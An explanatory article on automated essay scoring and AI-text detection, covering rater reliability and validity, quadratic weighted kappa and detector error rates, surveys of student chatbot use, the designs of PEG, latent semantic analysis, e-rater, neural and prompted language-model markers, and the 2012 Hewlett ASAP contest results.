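# Automated essay scoring and AI-text detection: how reliably software judges the quality and authorship of student essays written with chatbots

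## What a grade and an authorship flag each claim

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to give an essay the mark a trained human would give it. The software may be a scoring engine, which is built for the purpose and trained on essays that people have already marked, or a chatbot marker, which is a general-purpose language model prompted to mark essays. AI-text detection is the use of software to estimate whether a language model produced a text. Scoring is much older than detection. The American researcher Ellis Page argued for it in 1966, and testing companies have used it commercially since the late 1990s. Detection became an everyday concern for schools and universities after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and students began handing in essays written partly or wholly by chatbots.

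A teacher can now run an essay through a scoring program and an AI-text detector, and get back a mark and an estimate of whether a chatbot wrote it. Both outputs describe the text, but people use them to draw conclusions about the student. An admissions officer or an employer infers from the mark that the student can argue, can write clear prose, or knows some history. A detector flags a text when its score passes a set level, and a tutor infers from the flag that the student did not write the essay. These inferences can be wrong even when the software has judged the text correctly.

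### Three students

Suppose three students hand in essays on the same question. Alice writes hers alone. Paul writes an essay with his own argument and evidence, then pastes it into a chatbot and asks it to smooth the prose. Dana types the question into a chatbot and submits the draft that comes back. Paul's essay is AI-assisted and Dana's is AI-written.

An examiner who doesn't know how the three essays were written finds them equally good and gives each the top mark. The mark fits all three texts. It is also decent evidence of what Alice can do, but almost no evidence of what Dana can do, because Dana only copied the question into a chatbot. What it shows about Paul depends on what the examiner wanted to assess. In a history course that tests building an argument from sources, his mark means roughly what it would have meant without the chatbot. In an English composition course it doesn't,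 because the chatbot did the part being tested.

A flag would be right on Dana's essay and wrong on Alice's. It would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong on Paul's, because the ideas are his but some of the sentences are not. A flag also doesn't show whether his tutor allowed polishing.

### Rubrics, raters and what a mark measures

Examiners set out the criteria for each mark in a written rubric. A holistic rubric has one overall mark, while an analytic rubric has a separate mark for each criterion, such as organisation, evidence or grammar. A human rater is a person trained to mark essays against the rubric. In large examinations, two raters often mark each essay independently, and a third, more experienced rater steps in when they differ by more than one mark.

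Examiners need that third rater because essays are hard to mark reliably. Reliability is the degree to which an essay would get the same mark from another rater, or from the same rater on another day. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite older figures from British psychology degrees, where correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Scoring software is usually tested against human marks, so inconsistency in those marks makes the test results less reliable too. When the software disagrees with one rater, the software may be wrong, or a second rater might also have disagreed with the first.

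Validity is whether a mark supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Test designers call the ability they want to measure the construct, which for an essay exam might be written argument. Two raters who marked only by counting words would be perfectly reliable, but an employer could learn almost nothing from their marks about how well a student argues.

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) define a submission as valid if it represents what the student can actually do. They treat validity as a property of the assessment occasion, not of the test paper, and as a claim that an assessor can support with evidence but never finally prove. The idea that validity rests on an interpretation goes back to the measurement theorists Messick and Kane in the 1990s, according to UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute*.

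On this account, Dana's top mark is invalid, although the same mark from the same examiner and rubric is valid for Alice. This is true whether or not Dana cheated in a moral sense, and the examiner made no mistake. Marking has always assumed that a student who hands in a good essay could have written it. That was never quite safe, since students could pay a ghostwriter or get help from a parent, but a chatbot removes the cost and most of the delay. Igor Chirikov, a higher education researcher at UC Berkeley, told Kapoor in an interview that a student can now generate and submit an assignment in under 30 minutes, and may get a good grade without developing the skill it was meant to build.

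Grades at one Texas university suggest this is happening on a large scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release to work out how much of each course was writing and coding. In courses with more of this work, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after the release, an increase of about 30% from the 2022 level.

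Chirikov found that grades rose more in courses where homework counted for more. A larger share of oral presentations, where a chatbot is less useful, had no effect on grades. This is good evidence that chatbots were doing some of the graded work. If students had simply been learning more with a chatbot's help, their grades should have risen as much in courses that relied on supervised exams. The evidence is weaker for essays in particular, because the study groups them with coding and doesn't record which students used a chatbot.

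Using a chatbot can help a student learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay, some with access to AI and some without. Everyone then took a knowledge test without AI. Access to AI during the study and writing raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Essay quality changed little. So Dana may have learned something about the topic, but her essay is poor evidence of that, and the researchers had to test students without the chatbot to measure what they had learned.

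### Measuring agreement with quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers who test scoring software usually report how closely its marks match those of human raters. They could just count the essays on which the two agree, but a machine can agree often by luck, and a plain count treats a near miss like a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for both:

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

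When one marker gives an essay the mark i and the other gives it j, on a scale with N possible marks, the disagreement has a weight of (i − j)² / (N − 1)². Identical marks weigh 0, and marks from opposite ends of the scale weigh 1. Because the difference is squared, a three-mark difference on one essay counts as much as one-mark differences on nine essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

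Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The human and the machine differ by one mark on essays 1, 8 and 9. Each disagreement has a weight of 1/9, so the average weight over all ten essays is 0.033. The chance figure is the average weight over all 100 pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, as if the essays had been shuffled, which is 0.14. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.033/0.14, or 0.76.

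Because QWK corrects for chance, a program that gave every essay a 3 would have a QWK of 0, even though it would match the human on four of these essays and come within one mark on nine.

All three of the machine's errors fall at the ends of the scale, although the figure of 0.76 looks respectable and the average marks hardly differ (2.9 from the human, 2.8 from the machine). The weakest essay gains a mark, and two of the three best lose one. With a pass mark of 2, the only student who should fail would pass, and two of the three students who earned a 4 would miss out on a scholarship that required it.

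QWK also doesn't show why two markers agree. Corsi and colleagues point out that assessors can reach the same mark on quite different evidence, one perhaps for the argument and the other for the vocabulary. If a machine matched the human rater perfectly on the essays of Alice, Paul and Dana, it would also repeat the rater's error about Dana.

### Thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each text a score, which in some detectors depends on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags texts that score above it. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, so it is the rate that should worry a student who wrote their own essay. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector fails to flag.

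Suppose a detector gives three AI-written essays scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three human-written essays scores of 60, 20 and 10. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because one human-written essay scored higher than one AI-written essay. With the threshold at 50, the detector wrongly flags one human-written essay in three and misses one AI-written essay in three. Raising the threshold to 65 removes the false positive, but the detector still misses the AI-written essay that scored 40. Lowering it to 30 catches every AI-written essay, but the detector again flags the human-written essay that scored 60.

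Researchers often describe a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The six essays above make nine pairs of one AI-written and one human-written text, and the AI-written one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. It isn't much help to a student, because whether an essay is flagged depends on the threshold in use.

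Essays like Paul's make all of these numbers harder to interpret. A flag on his essay counts as a false positive if the tester labeled the essay human-written, but as a success if the tester labeled it AI-written. Two tests of the same detector can therefore report different error rates if the testers label such essays differently.

False negatives also do harm, even though they lead to no accusation. Dawson and colleagues warn that detection software may give assessors false confidence in the students it does not flag. Dana's essay now looks safer than it did before the check, because it passed. How much a flag should count against a student depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of essays that are AI-written.

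### How many students use chatbots in assessed work

In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank. In the poll, 94% said they used generative AI to help with assessments. Much of this use is unlike Dana's, and the most common use, at 61%, was to get an explanation of a concept. But 12% had at some point put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in the 2025 survey and 3% in 2024. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, the reverse of Paul's method, since the chatbot drafted and the student polished.

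In the survey, one respondent reported constantly worrying about AI detection despite never having used AI to write an assignment, and another reported avoiding certain words in essays in case they triggered a flag.

American figures for copying are a little lower. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Dartmouth College and a separate national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges. In the national sample, 8% said they copy and paste AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers do (Dartmouth, 2026). The gap is also large for drafting essays. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports that 23% said they used AI for this and 54% said their peers did.

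Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think some students are hiding their own cheating, which seems very likely. They also think students may overestimate how often their peers cheat, or may be reporting the worst thing they have seen anyone do. A student with one friend who pastes from ChatGPT can truthfully say that peers do it, so the 50% doesn't measure how many students copy. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* shows a similar gap for AI use in general, with 20% of students saying they always or usually used AI and 74% believing their peers did. The national sample also includes few students in essay-heavy subjects, with only 4% studying arts and humanities.

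For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 35% had used them to edit something they had written for school. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

People tend to underreport cheating when asked directly, so one large study tried to avoid this by asking indirectly. It surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024 and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat. Chirikov, who led the study, told Kapoor that the figure was conservative because it counted only students who recognised that their use broke the rules. He also said the survey already felt dated.

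Teachers report much higher numbers, but they are answering a different question. When the College Board surveyed more than 3,000 American college faculty, 74% reported that students were using AI to write essays or papers. That is a share of teachers, not of students, and a teacher with one student who does this could give the same answer as a teacher with thirty.

The highest count of actual essays comes from a detector. Turnitin, which sells text-checking software to universities, found "at least some" evidence of AI writing in half of the student work its detection tools assessed, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). Such a count can group Paul's essay with Dana's. It also includes any of Alice's essays that the software flagged by mistake and omits every AI-written essay it missed.

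## How essay-scoring software turns text into a grade

A scoring program turns an essay's text into measurements, then turns those measurements into a numerical mark. The main designs since the 1960s differ in whether a researcher chooses the measurements or a program learns them from examples, and in how many marked essays they need before they can score new ones.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. His computer could count words but couldn't tell whether a word was apt or an argument sound, so he looked for countable features that tended to go with the qualities teachers cared about. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page called a quality of real interest a "trin", for intrinsic, and its countable stand-in a "prox", for approximation. For the trin of apt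 word choice, the prox was the proportion of uncommon words, which the computer found by checking each word against a list of common ones.

For the first trial Page used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers judged each essay independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 measured 30 proxes in each. They included the number of words, commas and spelling errors, the average word length, and whether the essay had a title. Page then ran a multiple regression, which predicts a mark from a weighted sum of the measurements:

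predicted mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is a measurement and each b is a weight. The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted marks and the teachers' marks.

Longer words correlated with higher marks (0.51), and common words with lower marks (−0.48). Apostrophes also correlated with lower marks (−0.23), probably because informal writing uses more contractions. Teachers are unlikely to deduct marks for apostrophes themselves, but a regression can use any feature that correlates with marks in the marked essays, whatever the reason for the correlation.

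The weighted sum correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' combined judgement. In a stricter test, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to mark 138 essays by other students. He then printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and a reader could not tell from them which judge was the computer. This was easy to achieve because the teachers agreed only moderately with each other.

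Some critics told Page that a computer might be able to judge mechanics but would fail to judge originality. So he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) about as well as those for mechanics (0.69), although none of them measured creativity. Students who write well tend to do several things well, and a rater's overall impression of an essay can influence each rating (the halo effect). Either would let a count of commas and long words predict a rating for creativity.

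PEG was impractical in the 1960s because computing was too expensive, and Page returned to it when desktop computers became common. Education Week (1995) described a trial of the revived program on 1,314 essays from an exam that 33 American states used to license teachers. The researchers tuned the program on 1,014 of them. PEG therefore needed many marked essays but not the rubric, which the raters had already applied.

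### Latent semantic analysis and the Intelligent Essay Assessor

PEG's proxes captured very little about an essay's subject. *Methodological Approaches to Online Scoring of Essays* (Chung and O'Neil, 1997) compared this kind of surface analysis with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a newer method based on the words themselves. Thomas Landauer and Peter Foltz built a scoring engine around LSA called the Intelligent Essay Assessor, and first used it in 1997 on essays from their own undergraduate courses. The education company Pearson now sells the engine.

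LSA starts from a large table with a row for every word and a column for every passage in a body of text, such as a textbook. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage. In this raw table, a passage about doctors and hospitals has nothing in common with one about physicians and clinics. LSA therefore compresses the table X with a technique called singular value decomposition:

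X ≈ U S Vᵀ

U holds coordinates for the words, V holds coordinates for the passages, and S gives the importance of each dimension. The method keeps only the most important dimensions, usually a few hundred. With the rest discarded, words that appear in similar contexts have similar coordinates, so "doctor" is near "physician" even if no passage contains both.

The program places an essay in the same space by combining the coordinates of its words. It measures the similarity of two essays by the cosine of the angle between their directions from the origin, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when the essays are unrelated. To mark a new essay, the program finds the marked essays closest to it and averages their marks, giving closer essays more weight. If the three closest have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and marks of 5, 4 and 4, the new essay gets (0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.7 × 4) ÷ 2.4,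 or about 4.4. The full engine combines this score with other measures.

An examiner using this method needs marked essays on the same question and enough text on the subject for the program to learn which words are related. The method ignores word order, so it gives "Germany invaded France" and "France invaded Germany" the same position.

### The features in e-rater

E-rater belongs to ETS, the American testing organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, and has been in commercial use since 1999. It follows Page's plan with better measurements. The first version had more than 60 features and used different ones for different essay questions. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) write that in such systems a feature can raise the mark on one question and lower it on another, which makes it hard to explain what the mark means. Their version has ten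 features, which an examiner can use for every question.

Four of the features count faults in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammatical errors, the software first counts pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech in a large body of edited text. It then searches the student's essay for pairs, such as "these house", that are much rarer in the edited text than chance would predict. Usage covers faults such as missing articles, and mechanics covers punctuation and capital letters. Style covers repeated words, passive sentences, and very long or short sentences. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students’ Writing Skills*, call the smaller counts inside each feature microfeatures.

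A long essay has room for more errors, so e-rater divides the count by the number of words. It also adds 1 to the count, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero:

error measure = log((errors + 1) ÷ words)

Because the formula adds 1 to the error count, it rates a flawless 500-word essay as cleaner than a flawless 100-word essay. The longer essay gets the logarithm of 1/500, while the shorter one gets the logarithm of 1/100.

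To assess organisation and development, e-rater divides the essay into discourse units, such as the thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The program that does this was trained on essays whose units people had labelled by hand. In the 2006 version, the organisation feature measured how far an essay fell short of a template with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, so a fourth main point did not raise this feature's score.

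*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives simpler definitions, in which organisation is the logarithm of the number of discourse units and development is the logarithm of their average length. The 200 human-written GRE essays in the study averaged 2.11 on organisation and 4.29 on development, corresponding to roughly 8 units of 73 words each.

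Under these definitions, the two features add up to something familiar:

log(units) + log(words ÷ units) = log(words)

If every word belongs to some unit, organisation and development together give the essay's length. Attali and Burstein tried to keep length out of the individual features, but an engine that gives both of these a large weight still rewards length. They warn that a program that scored essays on length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other.

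Two more features measure word complexity. One is the average number of letters per word, and the other is an index of how rare the words are in ordinary text.

The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of marked essays on the same question. Deane and Quinlan call the method a close relative of LSA, but e-rater skips the compression step. It pools the marked essays at each mark from 1 to 6 and gives every word a weight in each pool:

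weight = (uses of the word in the pool ÷ uses of the pool's commonest word) × log(all essays ÷ essays containing the word)

A word that appears in every essay gets a weight of zero, because the total number of essays divided by the number containing the word is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A word that is frequent at one mark and absent from most other essays gets a high weight. E-rater weights the words of the new essay in a similar way, then calculates the cosine between these weights and those of each of the six pools, one for each mark. One feature is the mark of the most similar pool, and the other is the essay's similarity to the top-scoring pool.

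### From features to a mark

E-rater standardises each feature, expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and takes a weighted average of the results. It then stretches and shifts the scores so that they have the same average and spread as one human rater's marks.

The stretching matters because plain regression bunches marks towards the middle of the scale, giving too few very high or very low ones. Attali and Burstein note that leaving the marks bunched would usually produce better agreement figures, but they wanted a machine used as a second rater to spread its marks as widely as the first. Chen, Fife and colleagues (2016), in *Building e-rater Scoring Models Using Machine Learning Methods*, later replaced the regression with support vector machines, a more flexible way of combining the features, which improved agreement with human raters at the ends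 of the scale.

Organisation and development carry the largest weights. The two vocabulary features together account for only 15% of the weight on average. Even when students must criticise an argument on the GMAT, a business school entrance exam, more than 70% of the weight falls on features unrelated to content.

ETS staff can derive the weights from a regression or set them by judgement. Attali and Burstein found that scores from one fixed set of weights matched human raters' scores about as well as scores from weights fitted to each exam. Page's colleague Dieter Paulus had similarly concluded in 1967 that much elaborate statistical tuning might be a waste of time. The features overlap so much that moving weight from one to another changes few marks.

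Attali and Burstein, who both worked for ETS, tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays. They found that it agreed with a second human rater at least as well as the first human rater did, except on the GMAT argument questions.

A model for a single question needs a few hundred marked essays on that question. A generic model uses marked essays from many questions in the same exam. It can mark answers to a new question without any marked examples, provided it leaves out the two vocabulary features. ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* states that the engine cannot read. The engine stores a formula and applies it to each new essay.

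### One invented essay

The essay, exam and numbers in this example are invented, and the formula has four features instead of ten. The software divides the 300-word essay into 8 discourse units averaging 37.5 words each and finds 5 errors. The average word has 4.6 letters.

The organisation value is log 8, or 2.08, and the development value is log 37.5, or 3.62. The accuracy value is 3.91, which is the error measure, log(6/300), with its sign reversed so that a higher number means fewer errors. The averages and standard deviations in the table come from a set of marked essays, and the weights come from a regression on the same essays.

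| Feature | This essay | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 2.08 | 1.90 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Development | 3.62 | 3.80 | 0.30 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy | 3.91 | 3.60 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Word length | 4.60 | 4.40 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.26. Across the marked essays, these totals average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the human marks average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The essay's mark is therefore 3.5 + 1.2 × (0.26 ÷ 0.5), or about 4.1, which the program rounds to 4.

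If the student adds 100 error-free words to the existing points, with the same average word length, the units grow to 50 words each and the error rate falls. The same calculation now gives 5.1, and the essay gets a 5. The formula would give the same result whether the extra words were a telling example or padding. Changing the date of a battle from 1815 to 1851 would not affect the mark either.

None of the measures in the table assesses the quality of an argument, but scores based on such measures track human judgements of the whole essay. Deane and Quinlan suggest this is because working memory is limited, so writers who struggle with spelling and sentence construction have less attention left for ideas. Fluent, accurate prose is therefore indirect evidence that the writer could also plan and argue.

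That evidence is weaker in Paul's essay because a chatbot smoothed his sentences, so the grammar and usage features no longer reflect how much effort he put into his prose. E-rater's formula would still give those features the weight derived from essays by unaided students.

### Networks that learn their own features

Page and the e-rater team had to think of every feature themselves. A neural network can learn its own from marked essays. Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, built one of the first scorers of this kind. Their best single design has four stages:

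1. A lookup table replaces each word with a list of 50 numbers. The lists start from values learned on other text, and the network adjusts them during training.
2. A recurrent layer goes through the essay word by word. At each word it updates a list of 300 numbers, keeping some of what came before and discarding the rest. Researchers call this type of layer a long short-term memory network, or LSTM.
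3. The next stage averages these lists over the whole essay, so that essays of any length end up as 300 numbers.
4. A final layer multiplies the 300 numbers by weights, adds them up and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The program then converts it to the exam's own scale.

Before training, the network's marks are useless. During training, it marks essays that human raters have already marked, and an algorithm adjusts all its weights to reduce the average squared error. Page's regression had the same goal, but here training also shapes the measurements. Because the recurrent layer reads words in sequence, their order can affect the mark.

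Taghipour and Ng used the public essays from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize, with between about 700 and 1,800 marked essays for each of eight questions. A combination of their networks reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.761, compared with 0.705 for the better of two versions of an open-source engine with hand-made features. But the networks' scores are harder to explain than e-rater's, because a teacher can find out how many grammatical errors e-rater counted, while the 300 numbers a network uses don't correspond to named features of the essay.

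The network also kept only the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays. It replaced every other word with the same "unknown" marker, so it could not distinguish a well-chosen rare word from an unusual misspelling.

Later scorers build on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. In a transformer, the numbers that represent a word depend on the other words around it, so "bank" has different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". A company or laboratory first trains the transformer on a very large amount of ordinary text. The scorer's developers then fine-tune it by adding an output for the mark and continuing the training on marked essays. Because the network can already represent English text well, it only has to learn from a thousand student essays how marks relate to that text.

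Large transformers are expensive to run on millions of exam scripts, so Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari tested smaller ones in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* and challenged the assumption that bigger models mark better. Fine-tuned scorers of any size still need marked essays to train on, and they learn whatever went with high marks in those essays, including the raters' bad habits.

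### Prompting a language model to mark

A chatbot can mark essays without any already marked ones from the school or exam. The examiner writes a prompt that asks for a mark and includes the essay question, the student's text, and usually the rubric. Some examiners add a few marked essays as examples. These can show the model how local raters use the scale, but they don't change its weights.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When the prompt ends where the mark should go, most of the probability should fall on digits. Suppose a model gives a 3 a probability of 0.2, a 4 a probability of 0.5, and a 5 a probability of 0.3. A program with access to these probabilities can calculate the expected mark, 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5, or 4.1. A teacher using an ordinary chat window sees only one digit. If the chatbot draws that digit at random according to the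 probabilities, the same essay can get a 3 on one attempt and a 5 on another.

Many chatbots that mark essays also write comments or give a separate mark for each criterion. These may not show how the model arrived at the overall mark. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined a closely related question in 25 open-weight language models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The models marked 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students.

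The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model just before it gave a mark, then tried to predict the human raters' overall marks from them. At the best layer of each model, the predictions accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in marks on the longest task, an essay of about 214 words, but only 43% for short answers of about 47 words. The signal usually faded before the last layer, so a model can contain information about an essay's quality but make little use of it in the mark.

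To study each criterion separately, the researchers had another language model rewrite 26 good responses so that each new version was worse on a single criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. They then compared the internal numbers that the model under study produced for the good and damaged versions, and found a "direction" for each criterion. In the two longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct. The directions for grammar and for the relevance of the argument were almost unrelated.

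Then they pushed the models along these directions during marking. If a model had a separate control for grammar, a push in the grammar direction should raise the mark of an essay with damaged grammar more than a push in the vocabulary direction would. It did, but the difference was less than a hundredth of a mark, or about 2% of the effect. Spelling and punctuation had the largest effect overall, while relevance of the argument had no detectable effect on the mark.

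Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may be blurring criteria that the test keeps separate, or that they may be reproducing the halo effect in human marking. In the second case, the models resemble the teachers whose creativity ratings Page could predict from word lengths. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation is right because they had only overall human marks for the 75 responses.

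The study provides little direct evidence about commercial chatbots. The largest of its models had about 10 billion parameters, none had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, and most agreed poorly with the human raters. But the seven that agreed best showed the same pattern, which suggests that a model can agree well with human raters on the overall mark without judging each quality separately. A teacher who gets "argument 5, grammar 3" from a chatbot can't assume the two scores are independent.

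Huang and colleagues report that the developers of the Duolingo English Test think scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The developers instead split writing ability into parts, and any feature that comes from a language model can affect the overall score only through the part it belongs to. Because they can measure how much each part contributes, their design keeps some of e-rater's openness.

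### What the software cannot observe

None of these programs can tell from an essay's text whether its claims are true. PEG and e-rater rely on features such as length, grammar and vocabulary, which can be the same in a false sentence as in a true one. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* recommends the engine for tasks that are scored for writing quality rather than for the correctness of claims. A fine-tuned network may learn to associate certain statements with low marks, but it gets no other information about whether they are true.

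A chatbot used as a marker is better able to check facts. It learned many in training, so it may well flag a claim that Waterloo was fought in 1851, and with web search it can look up others. It still can't confirm that a student interviewed her grandmother, or that a quotation comes from page 40 of a book it has no access to, and neither can a human rater who has only the essay.

None of these designs can tell who wrote an essay, and neither could the examiner who gave Dana the top mark. The marked essays don't help, because they record how good a text was, not how it was written. Deane and Quinlan argued in 2010 that to understand students' writing, researchers may need to study the process as well as the finished essay. A program would need a record of the drafting to do that, and none of these designs takes one as input.

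## The Automated Student Assessment Prize and what its results showed

In January 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, offered $100,000 through its Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) for software that could mark school essays the way trained people do. The call for entries, in KDnuggets' *Develop an automated scoring algorithm for student-written essays* (2012), asked data scientists for "fast, effective and affordable solutions". American state tests were mostly multiple choice, partly because essays take so long to mark, and the foundation hoped cheap marking would let states set more writing.

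Some states were already planning on machine scoring. Two groups of states were designing new exams for the Common Core, a set of shared school standards. One group, Smarter Balanced, had hoped in 2010 that machines would mark all the writing on its exams, according to Inside Higher Ed.

### A vendor study and two public contests

ASAP included a study of engines that companies were already selling. Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, who had worked under Ellis Page, ran it with the data scientist Ben Hamner. They had nine engines, including products from ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, score the same essays from state exams, and compared the marks with those of human raters. Shermis presented the results in April 2012. According to the paper's abstract, automated scoring was "capable of producing scores similar to human scores". The University of Akron went further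 in its press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

The public contest ran on Kaggle, a website where anyone can compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Contestants could see each other's scores in real time. The Hewlett Foundation counted about 250 participants and more than 2,500 entries. A team of three won the $60,000 first prize: Jason Tigg, a British particle physicist turned trader; Stefan Henß, a German graduate student; and Momchil Georgiev, an engineer at the US National Weather Service. Quillen (2012), in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced*, noted that none of the prizewinners had a background in education.

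Kaggle ranked the entries by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Bennett and Zhang (2016) report in *Validity and Automated Scoring* that the winners averaged 0.814 and the tenth-placed team 0.784. The top ten teams' scores were so close that the order of the prizes is weak evidence of which design was best.

It also gives little detail on how the programs worked. One exception is the sixth-placed entry, by the glacier scientist Martin O'Leary, which scored almost 0.80. O'Leary told Reuters that rare words didn't seem to earn students extra marks, so he had dropped them and counted punctuation instead. Commas were a very strong predictor. Bennett and Zhang quote this as a warning, because a contest that rewards only agreement gives entrants no reason to care whether a feature has anything to do with good writing.

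Later in 2012 the foundation held a second Kaggle contest, on short answers. Kaggle's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* puts the number of answers at over 27,000, with about 50 words in each. A 2015 paper, *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses*, analysed 25,683 answers to ten questions from three states. Companies and members of the public competed to match or beat the human raters. Scoring short answers is a different problem from scoring essays, because whether a 50-word answer is right depends mostly on what it states, and its length and fluency give a program little help.

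### The eight sets of essays

The essay study used 22,029 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. People had already marked the essays, which came from exams in six states. The organisers released about 60% of them with their marks as training data and split the rest into two equal test sets. The vendor results come from one of these sets, which had 4,343 essays, with 304 to 601 on each question.

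The numbers of training essays in the table are those Taghipour and Ng later listed for their neural networks. The last column shows how the organisers combined the human marks into the single reference mark that the machines had to predict.

| Set | Task | Training essays | Each rater's scale | Reference mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computers | Write to a newspaper about the effects of computers | 1,783 | 1–6 | Sum of both marks |
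| 2. Libraries | Argue about censorship in libraries | 1,800 | 1–6 for content and style, 1–4 for conventions | First rater's mark |
| 3. Cyclist | Explain how the setting affects a cyclist | 1,726 | 0–3 | Higher mark |
| 4. Hibiscus | Explain why a story ends as it does | 1,772 | 0–3 | Higher mark |
| 5. Memoir | Describe the mood of a memoir | 1,805 | 0–4 | Higher mark |
| 6. Airships | Describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | 1,800 | 0–4 | Higher mark |
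| 7. Patience | Tell a story about patience | 1,569 | 0–12 | Sum of both marks |
| 8. Laughter | Tell a story about laughter | 723 | 0–30 | Sum of both marks, with a third rater for some essays |

Many of these pieces are short. Sets 3 to 7 had average lengths between 99 and 173 words, and only the computer letters, the library essays and the laughter stories averaged more than 360 words.

### How the engines compared with human raters

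The next table gives the agreement between the two human raters, then the lowest and highest agreement that any of the nine engines reached with the reference mark. The median difference is the median, across the nine engines, of the engine's QWK minus the human raters' QWK. Bennett and Zhang calculated these differences from Shermis and Hamner's published figures.

| Set | Two human raters | Nine engines | Median difference | Engines above the human figure |
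|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.73 | 0.66–0.82 | +0.06 | 7 |
| Libraries, content and style | 0.80 | 0.62–0.74 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Libraries, conventions | 0.76 | 0.55–0.69 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0.77 | 0.65–0.75 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hibiscus | 0.85 | 0.67–0.81 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Memoir | 0.74 | 0.64–0.82 | +0.06 | 8 |
| Airships | 0.74 | 0.65–0.81 | +0.02 | 7 |
| Patience | 0.72 | 0.58–0.84 | +0.06 | 7 |
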